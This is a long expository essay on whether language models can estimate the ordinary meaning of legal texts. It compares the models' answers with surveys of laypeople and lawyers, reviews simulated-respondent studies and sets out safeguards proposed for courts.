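Martínez took seven of Llewellyn's pairs and found ten cases for each side of each pair, 140 in all. He added 20 cases in which the judge had relied on a dictionary and 20 in which the judge had relied on precedent or on reading the text alone. In every case the judge had claimed to follow the text's plain meaning. He left out cases that needed long extracts or a lot of background knowledge, and cases with texts so old that today's readers would be a poor guide to their meaning.

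He turned each case into a short question. For *Tate v. Ogg*, participants read the list of animals and said whether the law made it illegal to let a turkey run loose on enclosed land. They also rated their confidence and estimated what percentage of other people would agree with them.

The 4,533 laypeople came from Prolific and resembled the American population in age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Martínez emailed about 200,000 addresses to find lawyers, and the final sample included 2,373 of them. The lawyers were unpaid, but the two who best predicted other people's answers could win $500 each. Every participant answered eight questions, so each dispute received about 200 lay answers and 105 from lawyers. Martínez wanted at least 100 from each group, the size of Roberts's poll. He excluded people who failed either of two comprehension checks, one of which asked whether the rule "No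 vehicles are allowed in the park" allows large vehicles.

Martínez preregistered the study, publishing his planned sample sizes and main analyses before collecting the data. This prevents a researcher from trying many analyses and reporting the most favorable one. He treated the more popular answer to each question as the consensus, however narrow the margin, and measured its strength by the share of people who gave it.

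His preregistered test was whether this share would exceed 50 percent. This test is easy to pass, because the more popular of two answers always gets at least half the votes. Even if 200 people had answered by tossing coins, the more popular answer would have averaged about 53 percent. The size of the majorities is therefore more informative than whether they passed the test.

### How often readers and courts agreed

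On average, 75 percent of laypeople and 77 percent of lawyers gave the more popular answer. At least two thirds of laypeople agreed in 127 of the 180 disputes, but in nearly one in five the majority was under 60 percent. The lay and lawyer majorities gave the same answer in 146 disputes. Politics made little difference, since the Democratic and Republican majorities gave the same answer in 94 percent of disputes.

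The courts had adopted the reading most laypeople chose in 139 disputes (77 percent) and the one most lawyers chose in 143 (79 percent). Martínez mainly wanted to know whether judges choose the result they like and then cite a canon to justify it. A judge who did this would agree with most readers only about half the time, assuming his preferences were unrelated to how people read the text. Martínez concludes that judges generally try to follow the text but sometimes get it wrong.

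Laypeople disagreed with the courts more often on some canons than on others. A Pittsburgh school policy defined a weapon as a knife, firearm, explosive or other listed item, or any other "tool, instrument or implement capable of inflicting serious bodily injury". A court held that this did not include a sharpened pencil. It relied on *ejusdem generis*, the canon that general words after a list cover only things of the same kind. In the ten cases that courts decided using this canon, only 39 percent of laypeople on average agreed with the court. For the last-antecedent rule, 43 percent agreed.

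Martínez leaves open whether judges use canons to reach a reading or decide by instinct and cite the canons afterwards. The courts' 77 percent is therefore a score for judges who cite canons and dictionaries, and doesn't measure how well those tools work on their own. Judges also know English, so their score is consistent with Tobia's finding that people who had only a dictionary definition often misjudged what a word covers.

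The lawyers correctly predicted what most other lawyers would say 73 percent of the time, or 78 percent where there was a clear majority, but they correctly predicted what most laypeople would say only 56 percent of the time. Martínez compares these figures with the courts' record, which looks better.

But a lawyer's own answer matched the lawyer majority 77 percent of the time, because an average of 77 percent of lawyers were in the majority. The lawyers would have predicted their colleagues' answers better by assuming that everyone agreed with them. A layperson's own answer matched the lay majority 75 percent of the time. The courts matched the two majorities 79 and 77 percent of the time, only slightly more often than a single respondent did.

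### The same questions put to models

For the second study, Martínez tested seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, and later added models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Three of the OpenAI models (o1-mini, o1 and o3) were reasoning models.

He gave the models three kinds of prompt, matching the questions he had put to people. He asked for a yes-or-no interpretation, for the probability that an interpretation was correct, or for the percentage of lawyers or laypeople who would choose it. He read the token probabilities where OpenAI allowed it, and for the reasoning models he instead ran each prompt three times.

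Of the models, GPT-4 came closest to laypeople, matching the lay majority in 140 of the 180 disputes (78 percent), one more than the courts did. The model closest to lawyers was o3, which matched the majority of lawyers in 140 disputes, three fewer than the courts did. For the other models, Martínez reports the average share of people who gave the same answer as the model.

| Who or what answered | Laypeople who gave the same answer | Lawyers who gave the same answer |
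|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4 | best (140 of 180 majorities) | 70.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6% | 67.4% |
| o1-mini | 67.6% | 71.0% |
| o1 | 65.6% | 70.6% |
| o3 | 66.0% | best (140 of 180 majorities) |
| Another person from the same group (estimate) | about 66% | about 69% |
| Someone who always gave the majority's answer | 74.7% | 77.3% |

The last two rows are benchmarks for the others. A perfect guide to the majority would agree with only about three quarters of people, because the rest are in the minority. The estimate for another person comes from Martínez's figures on how evenly each group split. If 75 percent of people say yes to a question, two people picked at random will give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Averaging this rate of agreement over all the disputes gives about 66 percent for laypeople. The models agreed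 with laypeople about as often as laypeople agreed with each other.

From GPT-4 to o3, newer models did little better than older ones, and reasoning made no consistent difference. Companies have since released much stronger models, but the flat scores are a reason to doubt that strength alone will raise them.

Martínez concludes that the choice between leading models has little influence on performance. Their scores are similar, but models with the same score can be right about different cases. When he compared models from the four companies, each pair gave the same answer in more than 70 percent of the disputes, so two models could disagree in nearly 30 percent. In those disputes, a judge's choice between the two would change the answer. The models also seem to share some errors, because two models that were each right 77 percent of the time and erred independently would agree in only about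 65 percent of disputes (0.77² + 0.23²).

### Checks for memory, temperature and examples

All the cases were public, so a model might have learned the rulings in training. To check, Martínez asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o to name the case behind each question. GPT-4 named 5 percent correctly and GPT-4o about 11 percent, and excluding the cases they named made little difference to the results. GPT-4 agreed with 57 percent of lawyers on the cases it could name, compared with 71 percent on the rest.

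This is reassuring but isn't conclusive, because a model could have absorbed a ruling without being able to name the case from a short paraphrase. The overall score can't rule out memorisation either, since a model that repeated every ruling from memory would have matched the lay majority in 139 disputes, practically the same as GPT-4. Martínez's better evidence is that the model's answers often differed from the court's. In many of the cases about last antecedents and *ejusdem generis*, the model agreed with most readers and not with the court. GPT-4 also can't have memorised the survey answers, since OpenAI released it in 2023 and Martínez filed his plan for the survey in December 2024.

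To test the effect of temperature, he put every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 times at each of nine settings from 0 to 2. At every setting, the model's most common answer matched the lay majority in 137 or 138 disputes. The model gave its most common answer 99.7 percent of the time at a temperature of 0 and 95.7 percent at 2.

These answers were far more consistent than the ones Lee and Egbert got about the trampoline, perhaps because the model could answer only yes or no. That consistency is a drawback here, because a quarter of people typically disagreed with the majority, while the model almost always gave the same answer when asked the same question again. At every temperature, the model's share of yes answers differed from laypeople's by more than 30 percentage points on average. These results count against Newsom's suggestion in *Deleon* that a chatbot's answers vary in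 much the same way as speakers' answers.

Asking the model directly what percentage of laypeople would say yes worked much better. Its average error fell to about 17 points, compared with 22 for lawyers and 23 for laypeople making the same prediction. The model was slightly worse than lawyers at predicting other lawyers' answers.

Martínez also added between two and 18 other disputes to the prompt, each with the real percentage of people who had said yes, and the model's predictions improved further at every number he tried. He drew these examples from the same pair of canons as the question, so a court copying this method would first need survey results for similar disputes.

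He tested models with only one clear, neutral wording of the yes-or-no question. His scores don't measure how models respond to rewordings, which caused a lot of trouble in the studies of insurance and contract disputes.

### The judge or an error rate as the standard

Martínez concludes that the models' predictions of consensus "reliably match, though do not exceed" those of judges who cite canons and dictionaries. He recommends using models to supplement the traditional tools rather than replace them, and he opposes using models to decide whole cases.

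Purushothama and colleagues accept the numbers, which they call broadly compatible with the 83 percent they found for GPT-4 on insurance disputes, but they object to the conclusion. They argue that even if rewording were no problem, judges should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no well-calibrated indication of its confidence.

Courts departed from the lay majority in 41 of the 180 disputes, and GPT-4 did so in 40. An objection based on the error rate alone would therefore count equally against letting judges decide what words ordinarily mean. Since nobody proposes to stop judges from doing that, the critics need some other difference between judges and models, and there are at least two. Judges give reasons, which a higher court can examine and reject. Also, the courts' 41 errors came from many different judges, so they would tend to be scattered,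 whereas a single model used across the country would repeat the same mistake in every similar case.

Comparing the model with the court also assumes that the courts were trying to give the answer most readers would give to a short extract. But the judges had the whole statute or contract and both sides' arguments, while the models saw the same few lines as the survey participants. This makes the courts look worse than they are, because a judge who relied on a provision elsewhere in the statute would count as wrong even if every reader of the full text would have agreed.

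The choice of cases has the opposite effect. Martínez included only disputes in which the judge had called the meaning plain, and judges presumably say so more often when they feel sure. Judges would most want help with texts that courts have declared ambiguous, and Martínez acknowledges that readers might divide quite differently over those.

GPT-4 did badly where readers were closely divided. It matched the lay majority in 131 of the 157 disputes with a clear majority (83 percent), but in only nine of the other 23, which is no better than chance. As in the insurance disputes, a yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how closely readers are split.

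The percentages that models predict are a more promising signal. Martínez writes that the model's prediction error did not increase on the most ambiguous disputes, but his figures support this only in part. When the model predicted laypeople's views, its average error was about 19 points on disputes where fewer than 60 percent of them agreed, and 14 points where at least 90 percent did. For lawyers' views, the average error rose from 11 points in the clearest disputes to 36 in the closest. If 55 percent of laypeople hold a view, an error of 19 points could make them look like a strong majority or a clear minority.

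A small poll is another possible standard, and it is harder to beat than the courts' record or a fixed error rate. Judging by how closely laypeople divided on each dispute, a majority of three laypeople picked at random would have matched the national majority about 81 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4 or the courts. Roberts's poll of 100 would be far more accurate and would show how divided readers are. Martínez presents the courts' errors as a measure of what the legal system loses by not running such polls, and GPT-4's errors can be viewed the same way.

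### What a model would add to a judge's own reading

A model would add nothing to a judge's own reading of a text if the two always made the same mistakes, however accurate the model was. Martínez shows that the court's and the model's mistakes differ to some extent, most clearly in the cases about last antecedents and *ejusdem generis*, but doesn't report how many disputes both got wrong.

The totals still give part of the answer, which is that GPT-4 and the courts were right about the lay majority almost equally often when they disagreed. This holds however many errors they shared, because GPT-4 was wrong in 40 disputes and the courts in 41. If both were wrong in nine, roughly what chance would produce if their errors were unrelated, they would have disagreed in 63 disputes, with GPT-4 right in 32 and the courts in 31. If both were wrong in 30, they would have disagreed in 21, with GPT-4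 right in 11 and the courts in 10.

Following GPT-4 in these cases would have reversed a sound ruling for almost every mistaken one it corrected, so a judge has no reason to adopt the model's reading just because it differs from his own. A disagreement is better treated as a warning that the text may be less plain than it looks.

When the court and GPT-4 agree, they are more likely to be right if they share few errors. With nine shared errors, they would have been right in 108 of the 117 disputes on which they agreed, or 92 percent, a useful increase from the court's 77 percent alone. With 30, they would have been right in 129 of 159, or 81 percent, which hardly improves on the court's own record. Martínez has posted his data and code, so someone could count the shared errors and find out which figure is closer to the truth.

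In practice, a judge and a model might share more errors than these cases suggest. Martínez's models never saw the courts' opinions, but a judge's prompt may reveal his view and lead the model to agree with it.

Martínez also thinks the model could help curb overconfidence. Lawyers overestimated how many other lawyers shared their view about 71 percent of the time, while the model overestimated agreement in only 38 percent of disputes. This could help a judge decide whether a text is clear enough to settle the dispute. However, the model must have underestimated agreement in most of the other disputes. A court that relied on its percentages would sometimes find doubt where readers have little, and in an insurance case that mistake would tend to favour the policyholder.

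## Surveys in which the model plays the respondents

Martínez got much better estimates by asking a model what share of people would say yes than by repeatedly asking it the question itself and counting its answers. Two other studies tried to reproduce an entire survey in a similar way, using Tobia's questions about "vehicle". The more recent one reports a close match with the human answers, but the statistical test behind that claim is weak, and those answers may have been in the model's training data.

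### A spread of answers

A single answer doesn't show how closely readers are divided. Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, point out that if readers split 35, 33 and 32 percent among three readings of a word, the most common one would be shared by only about a third of them.

They therefore asked GPT-3.5 Turbo every question 100 times, at a temperature of 1, and used the share of yes answers to estimate the share of people who would say yes. They chose this model over the stronger GPT-4 because they feared that a more accurate model would suppress minority answers. Their 42,500 requests cost about $50.

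This plan assumes that a model's uncertainty reflects disagreement among people. Engel and McAdams tested the assumption on 25 objects from Tobia's study. Of the ordinary people Tobia asked, 97 percent said a truck is a vehicle, 51 percent said a wheelchair is, and 5 percent said a pair of crutches is.

### Four prompts and 25 objects

| What Engel and McAdams asked | What GPT-3.5 Turbo answered | p-value |
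|---|---|---|
| Is this a vehicle? | Always yes for 11 objects, always no for three | 0.0054 |
| Define "vehicle", then classify the object | Always yes for 12 objects | 0.0018 |
| What percentage of people said yes? | Averages near the middle for almost every object | 0.0019 |
| How many people said yes, from "(almost) none" to "(almost) all"? | Close for likely vehicles, too high for several unlikely ones | 0.2798 |

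The plain question produced answers that were far too one-sided. GPT-3.5 called a bicycle a vehicle every time, but only 67 percent of people did. It also called wheelchairs, toy cars and drones vehicles more than 85 percent of the time, although only 30 percent of people said yes to the toy car and 19 percent to the drone. Asking for a definition first, as Newsom had done with landscaping, made the answers slightly more one-sided.

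For the third prompt, Engel and McAdams told the model that 2,835 people had answered the question and asked what percentage had said yes. Its replies for a single object ranged from 0 to 100, so the averages were close to the middle whether the object was a car or a pogo stick. They thought a language model might handle words better than numbers, and replaced the percentages with seven phrases such as "very few" and "about half of them". This worked best. (Difficulty with percentages may be a weakness of older models, since Martínez got useful ones from a newer model.)

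Engel and McAdams had hoped that a model's repeated answers would vary as people's answers do, but on the plain question they didn't. The prompt that worked instead asks the model to estimate how other people voted, and the 100 repetitions only average out the noise in that estimate. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which concerns opinion surveys, likewise cites evidence that models describe the spread of opinion in a group better than they simulate it.

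### What the test compares

The p-values in the table come from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which here compares the 25 percentages of people who said yes with the 25 percentages from the model. For any cutoff, the test compares the share of each set at or below it. For example, 11 of the 25 human figures are at or below 50 percent. If 15 of the model's figures were too, the gap at that cutoff would be 4 in 25, or 16 percentage points. The test finds the largest gap at any cutoff, and the p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. Researchers usually call a difference significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

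A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, but a weak test can miss a large one. A coin with a 60 percent chance of heads would pass a standard fairness test about 95 percent of the time if tossed only ten times. With 25 numbers in each set, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't reach significance until the largest gap is 10 in 25, or 40 percentage points. Engel and McAdams acknowledge that their result of 0.2798 doesn't prove the two distributions are the same.

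The test result also doesn't depend on which object each percentage belongs to. If a model swapped its figures for trucks and crutches, so that nearly everyone supposedly called crutches a vehicle, the p-value would not change.

This can hide large gaps, such as the one for drones. With the best prompt, GPT-3.5's answers put drones at 76 percent, compared with 19 percent among people. Engel and McAdams note that the prompt was too inclusive for drones, toy cars and roller skates. Yet their later example of how a court might rely on the method involves someone who wants to fly a drone in a park that bans vehicles. The court cites the 76 percent against him, even though, on their own benchmark, about four in five people would agree with him that a drone is not a vehicle.

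That benchmark is also much smaller than Engel and McAdams suggest. They describe it as the answers of 2,835 people, but every percentage they report is a multiple of 1/73, so only about 73 people can have answered. Tobia randomly divided his 2,835 participants among ten words and four methods, which leaves about 70 per combination. With 73 people, a result near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The true figure for wheelchairs could easily be 40 or 60 percent, so researchers can't use this benchmark to show that a model matches the public more closely than that.

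A court would learn more from the size of the error on each object. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which surveys how researchers check simulated answers, describes a comparison of such answers with the World Values Survey in five countries. The comparison used the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the other. For a yes-or-no question, this is the difference between the two percentages of yes answers.

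### Adding a rule, a purpose or a date

Engel and McAdams then used their best prompt to test the effect of context, which Tobia's question had left out. When they told GPT-3.5 that the word appeared in a rule banning vehicles from a park, its estimates fell for nearly every object. They also tried four other rules. The estimate for a bicycle was 82 percent under a rule increasing the punishment for violent crimes committed with a vehicle, and 70 percent under a rule against driving a vehicle while drunk. The criminal rules generally produced broader readings. This troubled Engel and McAdams because courts traditionally read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

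Stating the purpose of the park rule made less difference. They tried six purposes, including preventing noise, saving space and protecting the park's beauty. One version explained that inattentive pedestrians had been colliding with cars and bicycles. The estimate for automobiles was 78 percent under that version, but 82 percent under the version about saving space, which didn't mention cars.

None of the differences between purposes for a single object reached the usual level of statistical significance. Engel and McAdams point out that this means little, because anyone can make a difference between two prompts significant by repeating them often enough. They calculate that 1,000 answers would be enough for the four-point gap and 20,000 for a one-point gap, but whether a gap is large enough to matter is a legal question.

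They suggest that the public would also pay little attention to the rule's purpose. This doesn't follow, because they had no human answers for any of the rules or purposes. Fallon's example of an ambulance answering an emergency suggests that readers do think about what a rule is for.

Finally, they asked how people would have understood "vehicle" in the 1950s. One prompt described a survey held at the time. Another described people today working out the general scope of the word in the 1950s and then applying it to the object. The estimates were mostly lower than those for the present day. The first prompt produced higher estimates than the second for golf carts, helicopters and mopeds, but lower ones for carriages, canoes and bicycles.

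For the drone, the estimate fell from 76 percent for the word alone to 55 percent with the park rule, and to 41 and 22 percent in the two historical versions. Engel and McAdams think such a series of estimates could help a court by showing that the dispute is really about whether present or past meaning governs. But only the first of these figures can be compared with human answers, and it was wrong by 56 percentage points.

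### Kruse's simulated participants

Kruse tried to improve on this by modelling the people in Tobia's survey. He chose ten characteristics that might affect how someone understands "vehicle", such as age, education and vehicle ownership, and estimated how common each was among workers on Mechanical Turk, the website where Tobia had recruited respondents. He then created 2,835 profiles that matched these estimates and sorted them into groups of 25 similar profiles.

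Kruse described each group by its most common traits and asked GPT-4o to predict the answer of the group, rather than of any individual in it, for each object. The model used the same seven-point scale as Engel and McAdams. With about 113 groups and 50 repetitions, this produced more than 5,000 predictions per object. Kruse averaged the predictions and compared the results with Tobia's.

With 25 objects, the p-value of 0.915 corresponds to a largest gap of 4 in 25, compared with about 7 in 25 for Engel and McAdams's best prompt. Kruse also reports that the two sets of answers were close for nearly every object. This closeness is better evidence than the p-value because it compares each prediction with the human figure for the same object.

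The cause of the improvement is less clear. Kruse changed the model as well as the method, and he doesn't report how GPT-4o performs with Engel and McAdams's simpler prompt. There may also have been little variation for the profiles to explain, since Tobia found that judges, law students and the general public gave very similar answers about vehicles.

Part of the match may come from reproducing careless answers. Five of the 73 people in the benchmark said that a vehicle is not a vehicle. Tobia suspected that a small number of participants were clicking at random or without much thought. Kruse's prompt included a hint that attention varies in online surveys, which would help a model reproduce such mistakes. The hint makes sense if the aim is to predict survey results, but careless answers don't help a court decide what a word ordinarily means.

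Gries had objected that models hallucinate and that their answers vary. Kruse replies that hallucination happens mostly where a model has little knowledge, as with obscure legal questions, and that the training text is full of evidence about everyday words. He addresses the variation by averaging thousands of predictions and by not letting users of his website, the Ordinary Meaning Bot, change the prompt or the temperature. Averaging removes random variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias.

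Kruse concedes that nobody can explain exactly how GPT-4o arrives at its predictions, and that this raises questions of legitimacy when a court uses them. But he argues that courts should compare the method with intuition, dictionaries and corpora, not with perfection. The comparison favours his method on "vehicle", because Tobia's participants often went wrong when they relied on a dictionary definition or corpus lines, whereas Kruse's figures closely followed the human ones.

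### Whether the model had seen the answers

Tobia's article appeared in the Harvard Law Review in 2020, and scholars have discussed it widely since. If GPT-4o's training text included his results, the model could reproduce them without being able to predict how people understand any other word. Researchers call this **contamination**. Engel and McAdams's prompts made contamination more likely to affect the model's answers, because they included the number 2,835, which could identify his study.

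Kruse accepts that he can't rule out contamination, but he doubts that it explains his result. Engel and McAdams asked for the overall percentages, which are public, while Kruse asked about groups of people with particular characteristics, whose answers Tobia never published. Kruse argues that if contamination were the explanation, Engel and McAdams should have had the closer match to Tobia's results.

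The two studies used different models, which weakens this argument. GPT-4o is newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and may have been trained on more text about Tobia's study. A model that had memorized the overall results could also give roughly the same figure for every group, and the average would then match the published percentages even if the model could not predict how the groups differ.

Future models will be harder to test on "vehicle", because Engel and McAdams printed the human percentage for every object and posted their data online. Tobia's last experiment also covered nine other words, with 25 items for each. Those results are public too, but fewer people have written about them. Running the Ordinary Meaning Bot unchanged on those nine words would show whether the method works beyond the word Kruse used to demonstrate it. A new survey would be an even better test if the model finished training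 before anyone published the results.

### Simulated opinion polls

Researchers have tested models far more often on opinions than on word meanings. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces optimism about simulated respondents to Argyle and colleagues, who described people's demographic characteristics to a model and reproduced broad patterns in American political surveys. Later researchers found that simulated answers could misrepresent subgroups and depended on how the answer options were ordered and labelled.

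Models seem to draw on more than similar wording. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) compared three models with two simple methods that predict a person's answer to one question from their answers to questions with similar meanings. The models generally matched people's answers better. However, the models were given about 20 to 80 percent of the real answers, and a court asking about a new word would usually have none.

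Recent results from polling organisations are less favourable. Smith (2026) of the Pew Research Center found in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that "digital twins", simulated copies of individual survey participants, estimated the public mood poorly and were especially inaccurate for Republicans and Black adults. His companion article, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

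These errors fit a pattern of stereotyping, in which the simulated members of a group are too similar to each other and too different from everyone else. In an invented example, 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of another agree with a statement, but 90 and 15 percent of their simulated members do. The overall average might still be about right because the errors partly cancel out, so someone who looked only at the average would miss them.

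Demographic profiles may contribute to the problem. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated people's attitudes to retirement and found that profiles based only on demographics produced less varied answers than profiles that included a person's answers to other survey questions. Kruse's profiles contained only demographics. According to *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), results from demographic profiles and invented personas also depend heavily on how the researcher words the prompt.

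Familiar questions can make a model look more accurate than it is. Morris, Leff and Enns ran four experiments for the survey company Verasight, reported in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* A system called THESEUS came within 2.1 percentage points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, and within 1.8 points on which party people wanted in Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Using newer models did not help. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the pattern is what one would expect if a model relies partly on published polls.

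Elections provide a fairer test, because no model can have trained on the result. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the margin between the two parties in 14 races. The simulated surveys were typically off by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls by 6.4. The difference is not very large, and 14 races are too few to measure it precisely.

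### From opinions to word meanings

Some of these problems probably matter less for ordinary meaning. Republicans and Democrats disagree far more about Trump than about whether a golf cart is a vehicle, and politics made little difference in Martínez's survey of legal disputes. A model that simulates Republicans crudely could therefore still estimate how Americans as a whole understand "vehicle". The risk is greater for regional words such as "toboggan", and for speakers whose English is scarce in the training data.

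Simulated respondents also fail to reproduce the correlations between a person's answers to different questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites research in which neither personas nor extra training reproduced these correlations in the World Values Survey. This matters to a sociologist who wants to know whether religious people are also more trusting, but less to a court, which usually needs only the share of readers who interpret a phrase in a particular way.

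The tendency to understate disagreement is a more serious problem for courts, because it could make an unclear insurance term look clear. Pew Research Center lists it among the common findings about AI estimates of public opinion, and models tested on legal questions often show it too.

The poor results on unfamiliar questions may carry over as well, because courts rarely ask about a word that researchers have already surveyed. But opinions about a new political issue can form within days, while word meanings change slowly and ordinary text contains plenty of evidence of them. A model might therefore be better at predicting how people would read an unfamiliar clause than at predicting the results of a new poll.

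Martínez's survey provides the most direct evidence because his questions concerned legal texts and his human answers were new. His model's estimates of lay opinion were wrong by about 17 percentage points on average, a much worse match than Kruse reports for "vehicle". Martínez's questions were also harder than whether a bus is a vehicle, so contamination may not explain the whole difference.

Researchers can reduce such errors by collecting some human answers and using them to correct the model. Suppose a model predicts that 70 percent of people will say yes to each of 50 questions. A small survey on ten of those questions finds an average of 55 percent, so the researchers lower the other 40 predictions by 15 points. This saves money when there are many similar questions. A court with one disputed phrase would have to survey people about that phrase to learn how far off the model was, and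 it could then use their answers directly.

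## Safeguards proposed for courts, and what they leave unsolved

Most proposals for using models in court assume that the judge has no survey of how people read the disputed phrase. The proposals try to reduce known faults of chatbots, such as answers that change with the wording of the question, unrecorded settings, and invented sources. These faults are easier to fix than a mismatch between a model's answers and what people understand the phrase to mean.

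### Recording, rewording and planning the questions

Waldon and colleagues think judges should not ask a chatbot directly what a term means. For anyone who uses a model anyway, they offer a five-point checklist: use open models, record the settings, try several models and prompts, check specific claims independently, and consult experts. They say these steps can "encourage—though not guarantee" robust and reproducible results.

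Anyone can download an open model and save a copy. Companies keep changing the models behind their chatbots, so a note that a judge used GPT-4o on a certain day doesn't let anyone question the same system a year later. If the judge used an open model, the opposing party can put follow-up questions to a saved copy, which Waldon and colleagues consider essential if a court treats the output as evidence of usage, and an appeals court can rerun the original query.

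An open model may be less accurate than a closed one. On the insurance disputes, the largest downloadable Llama came close to GPT-4, but it needs expensive hardware. Ministral, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, did clearly worse.

The record should include the model's exact version, the temperature, and every prompt and reply. Waldon and colleagues add two settings that a judge could easily overlook. One is how much earlier conversation the model takes into account, and the other is the limit on reply length, which can favour the shorter answer.

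Another proposed safeguard is for users to try several wordings on several models and report every reply. This is the best of the proposed defences against prompt sensitivity, though how well it works depends on who writes the wordings.

Miller proposes that judges file a research plan before they see any answers. The plan would name the models, prompts and settings, and the judge would have to explain any later departure from it and publish the complete transcript. Researchers in the health sciences often register their studies this way. The plan would restrain a judge who keeps rewording a question until he likes the answer, unless he has already tried the prompts in private. Miller accepts that a dishonest judge could get around the plan, and doesn't know who would enforce it or what an appeals court should do about a departure.

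Miller disagrees with Waldon and colleagues about which models courts should use. Miller wants courts to settle on the latest free versions of a few well-known chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Anyone could then try the judge's question at home. But free versions change often, so someone who tried it a month later might be using a different model. Miller also considered a model built specially for courts, but expects political disputes to block it, for example over the role of religious texts in its training.

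### Checking whether the answer is right

All of these steps mainly improve reliability. Checking claims independently comes closer to testing validity. It works well for quotations, because a judge can open the dictionary or case that a chatbot cites. A chatbot that searches the web makes this easier by providing links, though it may still misreport what the linked pages say. A claim about how speakers would ordinarily understand a phrase is harder to check, because there may be no source to open. Waldon and colleagues suggest that judges with enough time and money gather their own data through a corpus study or an experiment, with help from experienced researchers, but this is the evidence that the chatbot was supposed to replace.

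Experts can also notice when a judge has asked the wrong question. Waldon and colleagues say that linguists and AI researchers already file briefs in the Supreme Court, and they expect judges to hire more clerks with such training. They also give an example of a question that would mislead a judge even if the answer were reliable. A rule bans vehicles from Madrid's Retiro Park, which has a large lake. Most people might say that a canoe isn't a vehicle, yet the rule could plausibly cover canoes. A judge who asked only for the ordinary meaning of "vehicle" would miss this, even after surveying a million people.

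| Safeguard | Fault it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Open model and recorded settings | Others can't reproduce the answer | The same wrong answer comes back each time |
| Many repetitions | A rare reply passes for the usual one | All the replies can share a bias |
| Several wordings and models | One wording or one company decides the result | Models can make the same mistakes |
| A plan filed in advance | The user searches for a favourable prompt | The user can search before filing |
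| Checking quotations | The model invents a source | Claims about what speakers think may have no source |
| Comparing answers with people's on similar disputes | The model misjudges how people read | Its record may not hold for a new phrase |

Only the last row tests validity directly, and neither Miller's list nor the checklist includes it as a step to take before using a model.

### Asking for considerations and arguments

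Miller's other main proposal uses the variation between answers to look for considerations that keep coming up. The judge first uses a single prompt to ask a chatbot for 20 definitions of a term's ordinary meaning, each three sentences long. Next, the judge describes the basic facts and asks which of the 20 definitions would cover them, and why. Finally, the judge says what kind of document the word appears in, such as an insurance policy, and asks whether any of the classifications would change.

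Miller tried this on "landscaping" with ChatGPT, which counted an in-ground trampoline as landscaping under 13 of its 20 definitions. Miller warns against treating that count as strong evidence, because a second run would probably sort the definitions differently. All 20 definitions mention something built, such as a path, a patio or a fountain, so the split seems to depend on small differences in wording. ChatGPT also wrote them all in a single reply, where earlier definitions could influence later ones, so they are not 20 independent samples. In the last step, ChatGPT left out one of the definitions.

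ChatGPT's reasons included two distinctions that Newsom had already found in his dictionaries, one between changes that make land more useful and changes that make it look better, and the other between natural and built features. After Miller mentioned an insurance policy, the output also included the less obvious question of whether landscaping has to be visible, since people usually sink a trampoline into the ground so that it doesn't stand out. However, the Wikipedia definition that Snell's lawyers quoted already contained the word "visible".

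Miller also reads the answers in *Deleon* differently from Newsom, who looked for what they had in common. By Miller's count, four of Claude's ten replies mentioned blocking someone's path. A judge who keeps only what the answers share would discard this detail, but Miller thinks it could be a reason to look for further evidence, such as the provision's history.

Waldon and colleagues go further, suggesting that a judge ask the model for the strongest argument on each side instead of asking what the phrase means, and then check and weigh the arguments. They compare this to judges testing their reasoning on law clerks. A judge can't justify a ruling by saying that a clerk recommended it, and the same would apply to a chatbot. Because the output no longer serves as evidence of usage, they worry much less about how the company trained the model, and think that even a closed commercial chatbot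 would do.

They demonstrated the method on "physically restrained", a phrase from *Deleon*. They gave Ministral a version of Newsom's reading, that the phrase requires tangible force through bodily contact or a device, and asked for the strongest argument that ordinary speakers understand it this way. The reply contained six points, including the example "The police physically restrained the protester", which does suggest that the police touched someone. Another point was that people contrast physical restraint with psychological or verbal restraint.

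The reply also had serious faults. Its claims about common usage had no data behind them, and it relied on legal usage, which the prompt had ruled out and federal courts disagree about. It included a Merriam-Webster definition that doesn't exist. A judge who didn't check could have put that definition in an opinion.

In a new chat, Waldon and colleagues asked for the strongest argument against the same reading. This time the examples included a child told to stay in their room and a person who feels unable to leave a crowded room because of social norms. Waldon and colleagues doubted that ordinary speakers would call either one physically restrained.

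They then did their own linguistic analysis and found two uses of "restrained". A news report said that Senator Markwayne Mullin had to be "verbally restrained" by Senator Bernie Sanders from fighting a union leader, so words were the means of restraint. A sportswriter called the baseball pitcher Andy Pettitte "verbally restrained", meaning he was careful about what he said. The two uses don't combine well, so it sounds odd to say that Pettitte was restrained at a press conference and Mullin was as well at a Senate hearing. Similarly, "physically restrained" can describe someone held back by another person through physical means, or someone who holds back their own movements. A cashier who stands still because a robber is pointing a gun fits only the second description.

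Waldon and colleagues used the rest of the Sentencing Guidelines to choose between the two. The neighbouring clause increases the sentence if the robber "abducted" someone, which is something one person does to another. The Guidelines also define physical restraint as forcible restraint, "such as by being tied, bound, or locked up". They reached the same result as Newsom, but from the context rather than from the phrase alone. In February 2025 they sent their analysis to the Sentencing Commission, which writes the Guidelines. In April the Commission announced a proposed amendment consistent with it, under which the increase would apply if the robber restricted someone's movement "through physical contact or confinement".

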